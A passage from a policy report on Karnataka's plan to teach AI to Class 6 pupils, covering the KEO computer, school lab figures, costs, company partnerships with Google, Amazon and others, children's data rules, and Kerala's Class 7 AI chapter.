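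The English used in programming is another difficulty for children taught in Kannada. They can memorise "for", "if" and "print" as symbols, but error messages are harder because they are full sentences that children have to understand to fix a program.

Technical terms can confuse even children who speak English well. "Positive" usually means good, but in the scam lesson a positive is a message that the rule has flagged as a scam, and a "false positive" is one it has flagged by mistake. "False alarm" would be clearer in English and easier to translate. Teachers would also need help with the terms, since many would be explaining them in two languages. Asianet Newsable reported that the March 2026 budget included Rs 24 crore to train teachers in English for bilingual primary classes. That training could cover the vocabulary for AI lessons, but someone would first have to choose the Kannada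 words.

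## Computers for the lessons: KEO, donated laboratories and a Mysuru school

Most government schools with a Class 6 have no computer lab. Karnataka hopes to equip them with its own low-cost computer, KEO. Companies have also begun to donate equipment, and a science teacher in Mysuru has built up a small technology room himself.

### What KEO is

The state's IT department developed KEO, short for "Knowledge-driven, Economical and Open-source", with the state-owned Karnataka State Electronics Development Corporation (KEONICS). Deccan Chronicle's *Made In Karnataka* (2026) credits the machine to two semiconductor engineers from Bengaluru. The processor comes from ExaLeap, which has teams in Bengaluru and Pune, according to South First's *No internet?* (2026). Most of the details below come from the same source, and the list of connections comes from Business Today's *Karnataka launches low-cost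 AI computer KEO to boost digital access* (2025).

| Part | KEO |
|---|---|
| Processor | 64-bit, four cores, RISC-V design |
| AI unit | 4–5 trillion operations a second |
| Memory and storage | 8 GB and 32 GB |
| Operating system | Ubuntu, a free version of Linux |
| Connections | 4G, Wi-Fi, Ethernet, USB, HDMI |
| Price | Rs 18,999 |

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a chip carries out. Any company can design a RISC-V chip without paying for a licence, unlike a chip based on the proprietary ARM or x86 designs. However, many programs exist only for ARM and x86, and they won't run properly on KEO until someone builds a RISC-V version. The state should check that any classroom software has a RISC-V version before it writes lessons around it.

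Deccan Herald's *KEO AI computer* describes KEO as small enough to mistake for a power bank. A school therefore also needs a monitor, keyboard and mouse, which the price may not include.

### What a pupil can do on it

The AI unit lets KEO run small AI models without an internet connection. In one suggested exercise, a pupil writes a short Python program that passes a photograph to MobileNet, a compact image-recognition model. MobileNet uses roughly a billion arithmetic operations per photograph, so KEO should be able to classify one almost immediately.

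The standard version of MobileNet sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, which include jackfruit and custard apple but not mango. If a pupil shows it a mango, it will put the picture in some other category, perhaps with high confidence. This is a good way to show an eleven-year-old that the model can only sort pictures into the categories it was trained on. But MobileNet is already trained, so the class would still need an exercise like the one with mangoes and guavas to see how training works.

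Chatbots are harder to run on a machine like this. The language model has to fit into 8 GB of memory alongside the operating system, so only small models will work, and they tend to get more facts wrong than the large ones online.

KEO also comes with BUDDH, an AI tutor for school subjects. If a pupil asks "What is a cell?", it explains the idea and gives the textbook chapter and page. It can also set quizzes and answer follow-up questions. BUDDH works offline, but so far only in English. South First says in one passage that BUDDH covers Classes 6 to 10 and in another that it covers Classes 8 to 10. A second program, Shikshanapedia, offers videos and documents in Kannada and English, but only for Classes 8 to 12. A Class 6 child who studies in Kannada may therefore find almost nothing at her level on KEO.

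### The launch and the first machines

Shivakumar launched KEO in late August 2026. webindia123 reported that the government would first place 1,000 machines in government schools and eventually reach every government school, particularly in rural areas. He called the plan a commitment, not a pilot, and asked companies to help pay for it.

But in his own breakdown of the first batch, in South First's *Karnataka launches KEO AI PC*, only 310 of the 2,222 machines go to schools, with ten each for 31 residential schools. The other 1,912 go to rural public libraries called Arivu Kendras, which get four each. That was roughly the plan in June, when CIO Insider's *Karnataka Rolls Out AI-Ready KEO PCs* (2026) reported that most of an initial 2,000 would go to rural libraries. The 1,000 school machines could be a separate batch, but there is no public sign of one.

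The residential schools belong to the state's social welfare system, so the ordinary higher primary schools that the Class 6 plan depends on seem to get none of the first batch. There is apparently no public count of the machines delivered since August.

KEONICS's chairman, Sharath Kumar Bache Gowda, chose libraries partly because women, farmers and other residents use them too. That is sensible for serving a village but doesn't help much with timetabled lessons. Each of the state's 239 taluks, or sub-districts, has two KEO libraries and about a hundred government schools with a Class 6, so few classes could walk to one. Ordinary village libraries might be more useful, since 5,767 of them already have digital equipment.

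### What the schools have now

The Ministry of Education's *Functional Computer Labs and Internet in Government Schools* (2026) has the best official figures for this age group. Of Karnataka's 28,753 government schools with Class 6 or above in 2024–25, only 23 per cent had a computer lab and 40 per cent had internet. Both shares were the lowest of the five large southern states and below the national averages of 34 and 66 per cent. In Tamil Nadu, 97 per cent of such schools had a lab.

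| Measure | Schools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | All schools in Karnataka, 2024–25 | 99% |
| Any computer | All schools in Karnataka, 2024–25 | 55.7% |
| Internet | Karnataka government schools with Class 6 or above, 2024–25 | 40% |
| Computer lab | Karnataka government schools with Class 6 or above, 2024–25 | 23% |
| Working desktop | Government schools in five southern states, 2025–26 | 38.3% |
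| Working desktop | All government schools in India, 2025–26 | 25.5% |

The ministry's figures do not separate primary schools from high schools, so the share of higher primary schools with a lab can only be estimated. About 6,600 of the 28,753 schools have a lab. If all 5,024 government high schools had one, the remaining 1,600 or so labs would cover 7 per cent of the roughly 23,700 higher primary schools. If no high school had one, the share would be 28 per cent. The actual share is probably nearer 7 per cent, since high schools have more use for a lab.

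The desktop figures come from *Years after NEP spoke of digital literacy, 3 of 4 govt schools* (Anand, 2026), which uses the 2025–26 school census. Tamil Nadu accounts for more than half of the southern schools with a working desktop. Across the other four southern states, including Karnataka, the share with one is 24 per cent. Nationally, the share of government schools with a working desktop rose by only 5.3 percentage points in three years. At that pace, it would take about forty more years for every government school to have one.

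Electricity is less of a problem. More than 98 per cent of government schools have it, even if every Karnataka school without it is a government school. But the power can fail during a lesson, and a desktop computer with a separate monitor will then stop unless the school has a backup supply.

### What one set per school would cost

This estimate covers the roughly 23,700 higher primary schools. An average Class 6 has about 18 children, so three would share each machine if a school had six. The table also shows the cost of one machine for the teacher, four machines, as in the libraries, and ten, as in the residential schools. The last column adds an assumed Rs 7,000 per machine for a monitor, keyboard and mouse.

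| Machines per school | Total machines | Cost of KEO alone | With accessories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,700 | Rs 45 crore | Rs 62 crore |
| 4 | 94,800 | Rs 180 crore | Rs 246 crore |
| 6 | 142,200 | Rs 270 crore | Rs 370 crore |
| 10 | 237,000 | Rs 450 crore | Rs 616 crore |

Six per school is 64 times the first batch. Rs 370 crore is a quarter of what the national education department recommended for all elementary education in Karnataka in 2025–26. Schools that already have a lab could do without a new set, which would cut the cost to between Rs 266 crore and Rs 344 crore.

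The sum looks more manageable when spread over several years. If the machines last five years, Rs 370 crore comes to about Rs 1,760 a year for each Class 6 child, or under Rs 600 if Classes 7 and 8 use them as well. These figures exclude furniture, a lockable room, electricity and repairs. If one machine in twenty broke each year, technicians would have to repair about 7,100 annually, many of them in remote villages.

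Used laptops could reduce the cost. In July, the state government proposed that companies donate theirs to rural schools and local government bodies, Upadhyaya (2026) reported in *Kannada Prabha*. A laptop has its own screen, keyboard and battery, so it can keep working through a short power cut, and it can run software written for ordinary PCs. But donated laptops come in many models, often with worn batteries, and a mix of models makes a teacher's job harder than a set of identical KEOs would.

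### The VijAIpatha laboratories

Cyient, an engineering company, is paying for five pilot laboratories that are much better equipped than a few shared computers. Careers360's *FM Sitharaman launches 'VijAIpatha' labs in govt schools in Karnataka* (2025) reported that India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, launched the programme in December 2025 at a government girls' school in Hosapete taluk. Each laboratory is to have high-performance computers, robotics kits, sensors and a broadband connection, and the lessons use the CBSE's AI curriculum.

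According to the minister's office, the programme would benefit more than 2,000 pupils and train more than 200 teachers. That is about 400 pupils and 40 teachers for each laboratory. The average Karnataka school has six teachers, so most of the trainees presumably come from other schools. Training them may be the most useful part of the programme, because they can take what they learn back to schools that have no laboratory.

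The laboratories depend on company money, a good internet connection and enough pupils to make full use of the equipment. If each served 400 pupils, the state would need about 1,050 laboratories for Class 6 alone, though the minister's office calls the model "scalable". Children in small village schools would have to travel to reach one. The large campuses of the Karnataka Public Schools would be a better place for the laboratories. The pilot has no published results or cost per laboratory yet, so the state can't tell whether a laboratory is worth more than several sets of cheaper machines.

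### The Hinkal school

The government higher primary school in Hinkal, Mysuru, already has what the Chief Minister wants for the rest of the state. Murthy reported that its science teacher, Madhusudan K S, began a special learning programme in 2022 and offers coding from Class 6. Madhusudan wanted government school children to have the same chances with technology as those in private schools.

The school is well equipped for its kind. *National Teachers Awards* (Madhukalya, 2025) describes a "C-Lounge" with robotics kits, AI tools, a 3D printer and drones. Deccan Herald's *From chalk to circuits* describes a lesson in which one group of children used headsets to assemble a virtual car while another waited for the 3D printer to start on an object. Madhusudan received a national teaching award in 2025.

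But the programme depends largely on one man. He wrote his own lesson plans, found affordable kits and kept adapting his methods, according to Deccan Herald's *DH Changemakers 2026*. If he moved to another school, the lessons might stop even though the printer and drones would remain. Many of his pupils are the first in their families to go to school, so the programme is at least evidence that such children can take part in this kind of work. It is harder to tell how much they learn, because the accounts are admiring profiles of a teacher and do not compare his pupils with others.

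The state could copy his lesson plans more easily than it could find thousands of teachers like him. It could also release such teachers from some of their classes to train others. A hundred trainers, each teaching groups of twenty, could give five days of training to one teacher from every school with a Class 6. This would take about 59 working days, which is feasible over two school years.

### The laptop trial in Peru

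A large experiment in Peru gives a better idea of what computers do for children when the teaching stays much the same. One Laptop per Child was an international project to give cheap, sturdy laptops to children in poor countries, and Peru was its biggest customer. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán, Cueto and colleagues, 2017) compared about 320 rural primary schools. A lottery had decided which would get laptops first. In the schools that got them, computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18.

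After 15 months the children used computers much more, but their scores in mathematics and language were no better than those of children in the other schools. They did a little better on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed.

Cueto, Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues later followed 531 schools over ten years in *Laptops in the Long Run* and again found no significant effect on academic performance. The laptops did not make pupils more likely to finish school or enter university, and there were some signs that pupils moved through the grades more slowly. The earlier gains in general thinking skills did not appear in the later tests. Pupils became better at using computers, but their teachers did not, despite some training, and they rarely used the laptops in lessons.

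This is strong evidence against handing out machines to raise marks. It is weaker evidence against using KEO for AI lessons, since the trial did not test whether pupils can learn about AI. The improvement in computer skills is mildly encouraging. With three children to a machine, the Class 6 plan would also cost far less per child than Peru's programme, so it could achieve less and still be worthwhile.

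The government can also reply that KEO is meant to come with lessons. Shivakumar said that pupils could use it to learn coding, AI and electronics, and BUDDH follows the state syllabus closely enough to point to a page in the textbook. KEONICS and its partners are also preparing training material. But Peru's laptops came with educational software and digital books too, and its teachers had training. South First describes the KEO material as mainly documents that help teachers understand and operate the machine. A teacher who has read them will know how to start BUDDH but not what to teach a Class 6 group about AI. The government's reply will be much stronger once the state has written lessons on AI and tried them in ordinary schools.

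### AI lessons without a computer

Many of the lessons don't need KEO. NCERT's module for Classes 9 to 12, which its staff developed with two Indian Institutes of Technology, introduces AI through familiar situations and classroom activities, according to Hindustan Times. Teachers could use the same approach to teach younger children most of the topics in Karnataka's Class 9 course.

| Topic | On paper | What still needs a computer |
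|---|---|---|
| AI fundamentals | Sorting picture cards by a rule, then working out a rule from examples | Training a model on hundreds of examples |
| Data analytics | Counting vehicles and drawing a bar chart | Handling thousands of figures |
| Computer vision | Colouring squares on a grid to turn a letter into numbers | Testing a model on real photographs |
| Natural language processing | Counting warning words in messages | Analysing a large collection of text |
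| Generative AI | Building sentences with dice | Seeing how a real chatbot behaves |
| Python | Following a program line by line and predicting its result | Running the program and fixing mistakes |

The dice exercise shows how much a class can learn this way. The teacher writes six sentences on the board: "cats drink milk" (twice), "cows drink water", "cows eat grass", "goats eat grass" and "goats eat leaves". The pupils count how often each word starts a sentence and how often one word follows another, then turn the counts into a table to use with a die.

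| Current word | Next word |
|---|---|
| Start | 1–2 cats, 3–4 cows, 5–6 goats |
| cats | drink |
| cows | 1–3 drink, 4–6 eat |
| goats | eat |
| drink | 1–4 milk, 5–6 water |
| eat | 1–4 grass, 5–6 leaves |

A pupil who rolls 3, 2 and 4 gets "cows drink milk". Nobody wrote that sentence, and it is false of adult cows. It comes up once in nine tries on average (1/3 × 1/2 × 2/3), so a class of 18 making one sentence each can expect about two. Another pupil may get "cats drink water", which is also new but true. The table contains only counts of which word follows which, so it provides no check on whether a sentence is true. Real language models are much larger and use much more than the previous word, but they also build text piece by piece from patterns in examples and can produce fluent sentences that are wrong.

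The exercise wouldn't work if translated word for word. In Kannada the verb normally comes last, so the sentences would run "cats milk drink" and "cows water drink". "Milk" would follow only "cats", so the dice could never produce the mistake about cows. A Kannada version needs different sentences, in which two animals share the middle word. Whoever writes the material should test it in Kannada from the start.

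Paper lessons can't give children practice in finding out why a program won't run, and a class that has never used a chatbot may not believe how convincing its mistakes can be. But if paper lessons covered the rest of the course, schools could share computers. Providing one set of six for every ten schools would take 14,220 computers and cost about Rs 37 crore with accessories. Each school would have the set for about three weeks a year and could hold a lesson with it every day during that time. Laptops would suit this better than KEO, because someone would have to carry the computers from village to village.

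## Private companies as partners, and the example of Telangana

Somebody has to write the Class 6 lessons and train the teachers, whether pupils learn from paper or computers. Shivakumar hopes companies will help, and in October he pointed his officials to Google's work in neighbouring Telangana, as Deccan Chronicle reported. Telangana has large AI programmes in its government schools, but most of the documented ones involve Amazon and non-profit organisations, not Google.

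### What Google does in Telangana

There is little public information about Google's work in Telangana's schools, and no list of schools, count of pupils or contract seems to be available. The clearest link is Read Along, an AI reading tutor that helps children with their pronunciation as they read aloud. Google lists the Government of Telangana among the app's partners. The app doesn't teach children about AI.

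Google has also made broader agreements with the state. The company said an earlier memorandum was meant partly to "modernize schools for children", according to Telangana Today. In South First's *Google, Microsoft give an extra push to Telangana’s AI initiatives*, Preeti Lobana, who runs Google's business in India, named education as one of several areas in a later collaboration on AI. It isn't clear which schools, if any, these agreements reached.

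Google's *Improving digital skills and learning outcomes for students in Visakhapatnam, India* reports that 147 city schools received projectors, Google's Workspace software and a Chromebook laptop for every student. Visakhapatnam is not in Telangana but in Andhra Pradesh, the state from which Telangana separated in 2014.

In 2026 Google also began offering Indian teachers its AI Educator Series, a free course on using its AI tools. Google's *New partnerships to support India's educators and learners* (2026) names the governments of Maharashtra, Chhattisgarh and Assam, the territory of Ladakh, and Punjab's school board as partners. Telangana is not among them, although the course will be available in Telugu, its main language. Kannada is not among the six languages planned for the first year.

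Maharashtra's agreement is the best guide to what Google might offer Karnataka. The state signed a letter of intent for Google to train more than four lakh (400,000) teachers in government and aided schools over 18 months, at no cost to the state, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers* (2026). Karnataka has about 2.2 lakh teaching posts in its government primary and high schools, so a programme of that size could include every teacher. Free Press Journal's *Bihar Finalises Google MoU To Train Teachers In AI* (2026) reported in September that Bihar's agreement with Google is also for training teachers in AI tools.

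However, a teacher who has learned to plan a science lesson with Gemini, Google's chatbot, may still be unable to explain to eleven-year-olds why a classifier mistakes a green mango for a guava. If Karnataka wants Google's help with Class 6, it will need to ask for training in how to teach about AI, which is not what Google has mostly offered other states.

### Telangana's programme with Amazon and Pi Jam

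Telangana's largest AI programme is much closer to Karnataka's Class 6 plan. In April 2026 Telangana launched AI literacy lessons for Classes 5 to 9 with Amazon Future Engineer (the company's computer science education programme) and the Pi Jam Foundation (an Indian non-profit). Telangana Today's *Telangana launches AI literacy drive for 2 million students* (2026) reported that the state's curriculum body, SCERT Telangana, developed the textbook with support from Pi Jam on content and teaching.

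Pupils have about 25 hours of lessons a year, according to News On AIR's *Telangana Launches Major AI Literacy Programme for Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026). That is one lesson of about 43 minutes a week over a 35-week year, which a school could fit into its timetable far more easily than the CBSE's 210-hour course. The topics include data, decision-making systems, design thinking, digital citizenship and everyday uses of AI, according to Digital Learning's *Telangana Launches AI Literacy Drive for 2 Million Govt School Students*. Pupils can practise on CodeMitra, a state website.

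The textbook's title gives its subject as "digital learning", and several of these topics would suit an ordinary computing course. It is unclear how much of the 25 hours is spent on AI itself.

Spread over five classes, the figure of nearly two million pupils would mean about four lakh in each, roughly the same as the estimate for Class 6 in Karnataka's government schools. But Telangana has a little over half of Karnataka's population, so the figure may include pupils in other classes, or everyone in the state's government schools. It also doesn't show how many children have had the lessons.

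Equipment is scarce. The partners distributed 2,000 laptops, or one for every thousand pupils in the programme, to schools in the Hyderabad area and to Kasturba Gandhi Balika Vidyalayas, which are residential schools for girls from disadvantaged groups. *Only 44% Of Class 5 Students Can Read Class 2 Text* (Dammala, 2026) cites a white paper by the technology investor Prosus and Boston Consulting Group that counted 1,000 AI laboratories in Telangana's government high schools, though those laboratories don't help Class 6 children at primary schools.

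The most useful figure for Karnataka is the number of teachers trained. Telangana says it has trained more than 28,000 for the programme, somewhat more than the roughly 23,500 Karnataka would need to have one in every school with a Class 6. This shows that a state can at least put that many teachers through some kind of course. But the announcements don't include the length of the training, and there are no published results on how well the teachers teach or what their pupils have learned.

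Telangana's programme grew out of several years of smaller ones. Amazon (2023) described an expansion to 120 government schools, where children learned coding through games and colour-coded blocks of instructions. E Naveen Nicolas, who then ran the state's social welfare residential schools, called it a "pivotal step" for underprivileged students. He is now the state's director of school education and took part in the April launch. Karnataka has no partnership of that size to build on, so it would probably need longer.

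Pi Jam was also one of six organisations that signed agreements with Telangana in June 2025 to provide technology and teaching services free of charge, according to The Week's *Telangana inks pact with six organisations for Ed Tech facilities* (2025). Another was Khan Academy, which offers online practice in mathematics and science. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana marks digital STEM milestone reaching over 9 lakh students* reports that more than nine lakh pupils used it in the first year, nearly 80 per cent of the intended users. That reach is impressive, but the figure could include pupils who logged in only a few times.

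### Programming with a chatbot in five residential schools

The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity that promotes computing education, works with Telangana's social welfare residential schools. After a pilot in one school, all 238 institutions planned to teach coding in Classes 6 to 12 from 2025–26, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Gurukul Schools to Teach Coding*. The foundation agreed to support them for five years. Deccan Chronicle's *AI now a subject in Telangana schools* reported that the schools now examine pupils in coding and AI and give the subject full credit.

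In December 2025, five of the schools began to pilot an eight-lesson unit called "Programming with AI". It is for pupils aged 14 to 16, so it is closer to Karnataka's Class 9 course than to anything planned for Class 6. The pupils already know Scratch, the block-based language, and the unit teaches them Python with help from chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Introducing our new ‘Programming with AI’ unit* describes how the lessons progress:

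1. Pupils see Scratch blocks next to the Python code that does the same thing.
2. They receive a faulty program and a ready-made request, or prompt, which they give to a chatbot so that it will fix the mistakes.
3. They learn to divide a prompt into a goal and its context.
4. They use a fixed structure to write prompts for complete programs.
5. They compare pieces of code from chatbots and judge how good each one is.
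6. They finish with two projects in which they analyse real data.

A pupil working on rainfall might write "draw a bar chart of rainfall for each month" as the goal. The context could be "I have twelve numbers in a Python list called rain, starting with January". Without the context, the chatbot may write a program that does not fit the way the pupil has stored the figures and so does not run. Writing out the goal and context is useful practice in explaining a problem clearly, particularly for pupils learning English as a second language.

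Comparing code is probably the most valuable part of the unit. A chatbot can give two pupils different programs for the same prompt, and one may be wrong, so the unit uses these differences to teach. Pupils who only copied the chatbot's code would finish faster but learn much less about programming.

The foundation trained the teachers for three days, two in person and one online. They practised Python, wrote prompts, studied the limits of chatbots and went through the lesson plans. The training was short, but these teachers already taught science, technology or computing, and a Class 6 teacher who has never programmed would need more.

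The Raspberry Pi Foundation's early impressions were positive. Pupils were excited, many already used chatbots for other subjects, and they quickly learned to use them to find mistakes in code. But these impressions came from the first days of a pilot in five schools. The foundation planned to compare the unit with ordinary teaching and share the results in early 2026, but no evaluation appears to have followed. *Empowering India's digital future*, the foundation's evaluation of its earlier computing curriculum in Telangana and Odisha, reported that teachers were well equipped to teach that curriculum. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about learning to program with a chatbot.

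The order of the lessons is still worth copying. These pupils first learned to build programs from blocks, and began using typed code and chatbots at 14 or older. For Karnataka, that would mean Scratch or paper exercises in Class 6 and chatbots in Class 9.

### Karnataka's talks with Anthropic

Karnataka has also approached Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. Shivakumar met its representatives on 6 August 2026. Business Today's *From AI classrooms to smarter governance* (2026) reported that they discussed the planned AI university, large-scale training for students, support for start-ups and the use of AI in government. They also discussed certificates under NIPUNA, the state's skills programme.

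Upadhyaya (2026) reported in *Kannada Prabha* the next day that Karnataka wanted Anthropic's help to train about two lakh people before the university opens. Business Today reported that the state and the company were still exploring a partnership, although its headline described them as "teaming up".

Neither account mentions lessons for Class 6. Students who want a professional certificate are likely to be in college or close to it, so the talks have little to do with the school plan so far. Anthropic could still help write material or train teachers.

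### The case for company partners

The best argument for using company partners is speed. Telangana signed its agreement with Pi Jam in June 2025 and reported 28,000 trained teachers ten months later, though some of the work may have begun earlier. Karnataka has about six months before the next school year, and its education department may have few people who can write a good AI course.

Telangana's leaders make a related argument about fairness. Chief Minister Revanth Reddy said the six agreements of June 2025 reflected a commitment that "no child is left behind in this digital age", according to The News Minute's *Telangana govt signs MoU with Physics Wallah, other ed-tech companies*. Free services can reach schools that cannot afford to pay for them, and Shivakumar hopes for the same in rural Karnataka.

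The money involved is smaller than the publicity suggests. Amazon says it has spent about Rs 50 crore on the Future Engineer programme in India since 2022 and reached 4.8 million government school students. That is roughly Rs 104 per student, including the cost of its university scholarships. Two thousand KEO computers would cost Karnataka about Rs 3.8 crore, so the state could easily buy as many machines as Telangana received. Trained people and tested lessons are harder to buy, and Karnataka should probably ask companies for those first.

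Some teachers also argue that pupils will use AI whatever schools do. In Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), an American educator named Martin pointed out that nearly all of his students already had Gemini on their phones. He said what matters is "who is learning to use AI." This is a good reason to teach teenagers about chatbots, but a weaker one for teaching eleven-year-olds in villages, many of whom don't have their own phone.

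### The case against

One objection is that a company will teach its own product. The objection has some basis with Google, which describes the American version of its teacher course as "comprehensive Gemini training". Even lessons that don't require a particular product can promote a company. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped to fund and shape the Raspberry Pi Foundation's separate Experience AI lessons, which are used in several countries, including India. The laboratory is proud that the lessons feature its research and role models, according to the foundation's *Experience AI Impact report 2026* (2026). Children can learn a lot from such lessons, but they are unlikely to hear much criticism of the sponsor.

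Telangana has partly avoided this problem because its curriculum body developed the textbook. The state could keep teaching from it if Amazon left. Kerala relies on a public body instead of a company. Karnataka could accept outside help on similar terms, for example by owning the material and making sure each lesson works with more than one company's tools.

Dependence is a more serious worry once schools use a company's accounts every day. Google changed its policy on AI for schoolchildren twice in 2026. In August it switched on a Gemini tab in Google Classroom for many pupils under 18 whose schools had already given them access to Gemini or a related tool. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute, an American group that tests AI products for children, objected that Google had not asked schools first. Several administrators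 only learned of the change afterwards.

In November Google announced that it would turn AI tools off by default for school pupils, after criticism that it was pushing the tools on them while schools were still debating their use (Kitson, *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default*, 2026). The new controls will start in the United States and then spread worldwide, but CNA's article of the same title (2026) reported that Google had not set a date.

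According to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026), schools that restrict Google's AI tools will also lose Google Search on pupils' accounts. A school that has built its lessons around Google accounts would find that hard to accept. Most of Karnataka's higher primary schools don't yet depend on any company in this way, so the state can negotiate before they do.

Critics also argue that schoolchildren are future customers for these companies. Natasha Singer of the *New York Times* made this argument in 2017 about Google's cheap laptops and free classroom software. It also applies to chatbots, since a child who uses one company's product for seven years may well keep using it as an adult. Google has other interests in Karnataka too. *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres* (Rao, 2026) reports that Shivakumar hinted in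 July that the company might take part in the state's planned data centres. None of this makes Google's offer to schools bad, but the education department should judge it separately from the state's hopes for investment.

Torney's other objection is about safety. His institute tested Gemini's school version in January 2026 and rated it "High Risk". It found that the chatbot treated a pupil in the American sixth grade, who is about as old as a Class 6 child, the same as one about to leave school. Pupils could easily switch out of its learning mode and have it write whole essays. The chatbot also missed signs of serious mental illness. Google may have fixed some of these problems since, but the failure to adjust for age is especially relevant to Karnataka's plan, which would start at age eleven.

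Schools can use AI without giving children direct access to a chatbot. Banerjee (2026) reported in *Google’s AI Limits Raise Questions for Schools* that a school in Hyderabad was developing such a system to assess pupils' understanding.

### What the rules allow for an eleven-year-old

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. An organisation that decides how to use a child's personal data must first get a parent's "verifiable" consent. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour or aim advertising at them. The largest fine for breaking these rules is Rs 200 crore.

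Under detailed rules the government issued in November 2025, the organisation has to check that the person giving consent is an identifiable adult, so a parent's signature on a school form may not be enough. It can use reliable details it already holds or details the parent supplies, including through a government-backed digital service. That could be difficult for parents with no smartphone. These duties take effect in May 2027, a few weeks before the earliest realistic start for Class 6.

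Schools are exempt from needing parental consent to track pupils or monitor their behaviour if they do so for the school's educational activities or for children's safety. An AI tutor that records which sums a pupil gets wrong would probably qualify. It is less clear that a general chatbot would, since a child can talk to it about anything, including family or health.

A second exemption covers work that a public body does in a child's interests under the law. Karnataka might rely on it, because the state has a legal duty to educate children of this age. But neither exemption would obviously help a company that used the conversations for its own purposes. The contract should therefore let the company handle pupils' data only on the state's instructions.

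Chatbot companies also set their own age limits. The table gives their long-standing rules, which they can change at short notice.

| How the class uses a chatbot | Minimum age | Can an eleven-year-old take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT account | 13, with a parent's permission up to 18 | No |
| Personal Claude account | 18 | No |
| Personal Google account with Gemini | 13 for an account the child manages | Only if a parent supervises the account and Google offers Gemini on it |
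| Gemini on a Google school account | None | Yes, if the administrator turns it on |
| Teacher's account on a shared screen | Applies to the teacher | Yes, by watching and suggesting questions |

A teacher can't open a ChatGPT account for a Class 6 student who is under 13, even with her parents' permission, but the student could use Gemini through a Google school account. Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers* reported that Google had opened Gemini to these accounts regardless of age, with the data protections in its education terms.

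Google treats every pupil at a primary or secondary school as under 18 and restricts some features, unless an administrator records otherwise. The administrator also decides whether pupils get Gemini at all. A village school with six teachers is unlikely to have anyone who can manage these settings, so the education department would probably have to manage them centrally and decide for hundreds of thousands of children.

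The shared screen is much simpler. The class agrees on a question, the teacher types it, and the children check the answer against their textbook. No child needs an account, and the company receives no personal data about the pupils as long as the teacher leaves out their names and other details. It would also work in a school with one computer and an internet connection. A small language model running on a KEO computer could also avoid the need for accounts and send nothing to a company, but its safeguards might be weaker.

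Karnataka's politicians have been wary of children's screen time. In the March 2026 budget, Siddaramaiah proposed banning children under 16 from social media, citing the harm from increasing mobile phone use, as Shivani reported. Chatbots are not usually considered social media, so the ban might not affect AI lessons, depending on how the state defined the term. Supervised lessons would also be consistent with such a ban. But a parent might reasonably ask the government why a child who is too young for Instagram should have her own chatbot account.

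## Kerala's AI lessons in Class 7

Kerala, which borders Karnataka to the south, has taught AI to twelve-year-olds since June 2024, nearly two years longer than Telangana. The lessons are a chapter in the state's Class 7 textbook for information and communications technology (ICT). More than four lakh pupils were due to use the book in its first year, according to ThePrint's *Kerala includes Artificial Intelligence (AI) learning in school textbooks* (2024). Karnataka's government schools probably have about as many children in Class 6.

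Kerala Infrastructure and Technology for Education (KITE), the technology arm of the state's education department, runs the programme, supplies the software and trains the teachers. Its chief executive, K Anvar Sadath, also chairs the committee that drafts the ICT textbooks.

### One chapter among at least nine

Kerala's schools already taught ICT, so AI didn't need a new place in the timetable. A textbook the Kerala Department of General Education (2019) published five years earlier covered spreadsheets, poster design and some Python.

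AI takes up a small part of the Class 7 book. The first chapter is about analysing information, according to *Kerala Syllabus Class 7 Information and Communications Technology (ICT)* (2026), a set of online study notes. In *The Atlas on your Fingertips* (2026), pupils use a geography program, and in *Storytelling and Story Listening* (2026) they use software to practise English. Computer vision is Chapter 9. If each chapter takes the same amount of time, AI takes up at most a ninth of the year's ICT lessons. If there were two 40-minute lessons a week, for example, that would be about five hours a year, compared with 25 in Telangana's programme.

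Pupils also have some programming experience by Class 7, or will in future. The Week's *Kerala launches Information and Communications Technology textbooks for schools* (2025) describes how the revised textbooks gradually develop it.

| Class | What pupils do |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Play logic games |
| 4 | Make simple movements in Scratch |
| 5 | Program mathematical patterns |
| 6 | Build a first computer game, in which a baby mouse finds its mother |
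| 7 | Go further with coding and write the computer vision program |
| 8 | Continue with coding |
| 9–10 | Learn Python |

No child has yet followed this whole sequence. The revised Class 7 book came out in 2024 and the revised Class 4 and Class 6 books in 2025, so the first children to start Scratch with the new Class 4 book will reach Class 7 in 2028. Earlier pupils may have learned some Scratch from the old books. Most Class 6 children in Karnataka would have had none of this preparation, which is a reason to adapt the Class 7 chapter for them rather than copy it.

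Kerala publishes the book in Malayalam, English, Tamil and Kannada. The Kannada edition could be useful to Karnataka, since its translators have already found Kannada words for computer vision and face detection.

### The program that recognises facial expressions

In the chapter's best-known exercise, pupils write a program that looks at a face through the laptop's camera and shows a matching smiley. Sadath said that it would identify up to seven emotions. Pupils build it in PictoBlox, a program based on Scratch with extra blocks for AI and robotics. The study notes on this chapter, also called *Kerala Syllabus Class 7 Information and Communications Technology (ICT)*, set out roughly these steps:

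1. Delete the cartoon character that is already on the screen and upload a smiley in its place.
2. Add more smileys as "costumes", which are alternative pictures for the same character.
3. Turn on the camera and use a ready-made block to analyse the picture.
4. Add blocks that check which expression the software has found and switch to the matching smiley.
5. Make the program repeat, so that the smiley changes with the face.

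Written in ordinary words, a version with three expressions might look like this:

```
repeat forever
    analyse the picture from the camera
    if the expression is happy, show the smiling face
    if the expression is sad, show the frowning face
    if the expression is surprised, show the open-mouthed face
```

This is good programming practice. If a pupil puts the "analyse" step above the loop instead of inside it, the smiley stays on the first expression, and she has to work out why.

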